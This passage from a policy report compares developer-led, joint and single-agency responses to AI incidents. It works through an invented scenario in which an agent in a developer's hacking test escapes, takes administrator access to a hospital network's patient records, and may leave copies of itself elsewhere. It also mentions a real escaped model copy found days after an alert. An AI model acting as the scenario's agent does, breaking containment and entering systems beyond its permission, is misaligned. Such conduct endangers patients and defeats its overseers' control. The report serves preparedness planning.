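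The main objection is that an AI agency could do little of the work, since it has no detectives, ambulances or repair crews. Adding the agency would create another handoff before the news reached the organizations that have them. Giving it power over developers could also make them less open with it. One advantage FAS listed for putting its clearinghouse in NIST is that companies may worry less about reporting to an organization that is not a regulator. An agency that tests models can also cause an incident, as the UK institute did, and it would then be in charge of investigating itself.

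### An invented case: an agent in a hospital network

The following scenario is invented and set in February 2027, when the New York, Illinois and California reporting laws are all in force. Hospitals are plausible victims. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported that unauthorized AI agents will force hospitals to rethink security to avoid exposing personal information.

At 10 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer at an AI developer gets an alert that an agent in a hacking test has a connection to the outside world. The engineer looks through the agent's files and finds appointment lists from a regional network of three hospitals. The agent has administrator access to the hospitals' patient records system. Nobody at the hospitals has noticed. The largest hospital has the only stroke unit within 50 miles.

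The table shows who would act under each model and what gives them the power to do so. "No owner" marks a step, or part of one, that no law or plan assigns to anyone.

| Step | Developer-led | Joint | Single agency | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent, 10 p.m. | Developer | Developer | Developer | Control of its own computers |
| Tell the hospitals, by 11 p.m. | Developer, if it chooses. No owner | FBI or CISA, once the developer calls them. No owner for that call | AI agency, once the developer calls it. No owner for that call | Voluntary federal practices; PPD-41 for the FBI and CISA; no law yet for an AI agency |
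| Preserve evidence, from 11 p.m. | Developer and hospitals, separately. No owner for the combined record | FBI | FBI, with the AI agency reading the agent's logs | PPD-41, subpoenas and search warrants |
| Divert ambulances, about 1 a.m. | Hospitals and the local ambulance authority | Same | Same | Federal and state rules on emergency care |
| Trace copies, Saturday | Developer on its own systems. No owner elsewhere | FBI, while CISA warns others. No owner for declaring the search complete | FBI, with the AI agency's advice. No owner for declaring the search complete | PPD-41 and search warrants |
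| Inform the public, Saturday | Hospitals. No owner for explaining the AI's part | Hospitals, with the agencies | Hospitals, with the AI agency | Health privacy rules for patients; PPD-41 leaves most other announcements to the victim |
| Permit a restart, the next week | Developer's executives. No owner outside the company | Same. No owner outside the company | AI agency, if Congress gives it the power. No owner until then | Voluntary federal practices |

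**10 p.m. to 11 p.m.** The developer should stop the agent without asking anyone, because no agency could do it faster. Gekker and colleagues list actions an AI provider may need to take, such as isolating the servers that run a model, revoking access and restricting what agents can do. If the company follows OpenAI's new rule for alerts, the engineer has 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the test. If the company reacts as slowly as OpenAI did on July 19, 2026, the agent will still be running at 3:30 a.m.

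Stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. It may have changed a password that the laboratory's computers use to send blood test results to the wards. The engineer should save the agent's records before the test machine erases itself, because the hospitals will want a list of changes within the hour.

**11 p.m.** The models first differ at the call to the hospitals. In the developer-led model, the engineer can call immediately, but the company doesn't have to allow it, and a lawyer may want to wait until morning. The night operator may also mistake the engineer for a scammer, since the caller is a stranger who claims to be in the computer system and asks for the technical staff.

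In the joint model, the developer calls the FBI and an FBI agent calls the hospital, which is more likely to believe the FBI than the developer. If CISA is brought in as late as it was in the Colonial Pipeline case, it joins seven hours after the discovery, at 5 a.m. on Saturday. In the single-agency model, the response depends on whether someone at the AI agency answers the phone late on a Friday. NIST's center does not run emergency operations now, so Congress or the President would have to give it a duty desk and staff.

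The developer could avoid most of the delay by calling the hospitals and the FBI within minutes of each other. The hospitals' technical staff could then check the developer's warning by calling the FBI on its public number. This only needs a rule that the developer cannot wait to call the hospitals until it has called the FBI, and it needs no new agency.

At midnight, the hospitals want to wipe and rebuild the affected machines, but investigators want exact copies first. PPD-41 gives the FBI the lead on evidence, and an FBI agent can help the hospitals decide which machines to copy. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but the developer can choose whether to share its logs until the FBI obtains a subpoena or a warrant.

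The logs now contain patients' records. The developer would destroy evidence by deleting those records to protect the patients, but sharing the whole file would expose them to more strangers. Under the joint model, the FBI could take a sealed copy and leave the developer with a version that has the patients' details removed. An AI agency would understand the logs better than most detectives, but it may have no legal basis for holding medical records.

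Someone also has to understand the logs by Saturday morning. The developer's own staff are the best qualified to do this but also the least independent. LawAI's reserve corps would help only if its members already had clearances and could start reading the logs within hours. Hiring an expert in the usual way would take until at least May.

**1 a.m.** The hospitals have to decide whether to disconnect the records system. If they do, doctors and nurses will work on paper, and the emergency departments will slow down. Federal law requires a hospital to examine and stabilize anyone who arrives at its emergency department, but a hospital that lacks the staff or facilities can ask the local ambulance authority to send ambulances to other hospitals. No AI company or official in Washington takes part in the decision, whichever model applies.

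The one fact the hospitals do need from the developer is whether the agent only read appointment lists or could have altered drug doses and test results. If it only read lists, the emergency department may be able to stay open. A doctor can get the answer fastest by asking the engineer who has the logs. Going through the FBI or an AI agency adds at least one person who has to understand the question and pass it on, and investigators may hold back details, as the FBI did with the anthrax results in 2001. Whoever leads should therefore put the doctor and the engineer on the same call.

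Suppose the engineer cannot say yet, and the hospitals divert ambulances from 1 a.m. At 2:40 a.m. an ambulance takes a stroke patient to a hospital 40 minutes farther away. Like Colonial's shutdown, the precaution causes harm of its own, which a faster answer from the developer might have prevented.

**Saturday.** Most agents run by sending requests to a model on the developer's servers, so they stop when the developer cuts the connection. But an agent may have left programs or accounts on other companies' machines, or copied the model itself to a computer the developer does not control, so the search for copies covers both. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy a model's weights.

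The developer can search all of its own systems, but it has to ask for help elsewhere, and a cloud company may refuse to discuss a customer's account. The FBI can get a warrant, and in 2021 the Justice Department used court orders to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned Exchange email servers in the United States. If a copy is running abroad, foreign police have to agree to help.

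Meanwhile, CISA has to warn other hospitals, which need technical details to check their own networks. Those hospitals may well suspect criminals. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reported that CISA had warned in November about attackers who use AI tools to hit more targets faster with familiar methods. If the hospitals learned that this agent came from a company's test and that the company has switched it off, they would know what to look for and would not need to search for a criminal group.

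Nobody is responsible for declaring the search finished. OpenAI found another copy of its research model ten days after the July 19 alert. Until someone is willing to say that no copies remain, the hospitals have to choose between staying on paper and reconnecting systems that the agent might enter again.

By Saturday breakfast, local reporters know that ambulances are driving past the largest hospital. Residents mainly need to know where to go in an emergency, and the hospitals and local emergency managers can tell them. Under health privacy rules, the hospitals have up to 60 days to notify patients whose records the agent exposed, and they must also tell the news media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state.

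It is harder to decide who should explain the AI's part. The developer may say nothing, since no law requires it to make an announcement. In the joint model, the agencies could agree on one statement, but the two conflicting notices about cryptography in December 2026 suggest that they need to choose a spokesperson beforehand. An AI agency would be a natural choice to speak about the AI model, as long as it left medical advice to the hospitals.

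On Monday of the next week, the developer wants to resume its tests. The October practices advise it to check its containment first, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests too soon in July 2026. A joint group could object to a restart, but PPD-41 gives it no power to forbid one. The hospitals have no say in the decision, even if they are still rebuilding.

A single AI agency would be most useful here. Its staff could ask what had changed since Friday, test the new controls and refuse permission until they were satisfied. Its weaknesses would matter less because the decision can wait several days. The bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but that power would have to cover tests inside a company as well as public releases.

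Britain's arrangements would fill some of these gaps. A British hospital would know which department was responsible for patient safety, and the government would already have specialists who could read the agent's logs. But the UK AI Security Institute could not stop the developer from starting again on Monday. China's guidelines would have the company respond to the emergency quickly and assess its own response afterwards, again with no outside check unless regulators stepped in.

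### The hours against the deadlines

The published deadlines look slow beside this weekend. The table assumes, generously, that every clock starts when the engineer finds the hospital files.

| Deadline | When it falls | State of the response by then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (state laws, if death or serious injury is imminent; Apollo's proposal) | Saturday, 10 p.m. | The hospitals have been diverting ambulances for 21 hours |
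| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | Monday, 10 p.m. | The developer may already have resumed its tests |
| 15 days (California) | Saturday, two weeks after the diversion | The emergency is over, unless a copy turns up |

In practice, the state clocks would start later. At 10 p.m. on Friday nobody has been injured, so the agent's escape is probably not a critical safety incident under any of the three laws. It may become one if the delay harms the stroke patient, because the laws cover loss of control that results in injury. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether the agent or the hospitals' precaution caused the harm.

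The developer also might not hear about the patient, because the hospitals have to protect medical information. Suppose the doctors conclude on the following Wednesday that the longer journey caused lasting damage, and the hospitals tell the company that evening. The 72-hour reports to New York and Illinois would then be due on Saturday, eight days after the engineer found the agent. California's would be due 20 days after the discovery. The 24-hour rule would probably not apply, because the danger would have passed.

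The European code of practice would do somewhat better if it applied to this scenario. Its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches does not depend on injuries and would fall on Wednesday, which is still far too late to help the ambulance crews.

Written reports meant to help officials learn from the incident can wait this long, but the hospitals need to be called sooner. The deadline for that call should not depend on a legal judgment about injuries or catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could require a developer to call the victim and the FBI as soon as it finds its agent in someone else's network. The engineer in this case would have known enough to make both calls at 10 p.m. on Friday.
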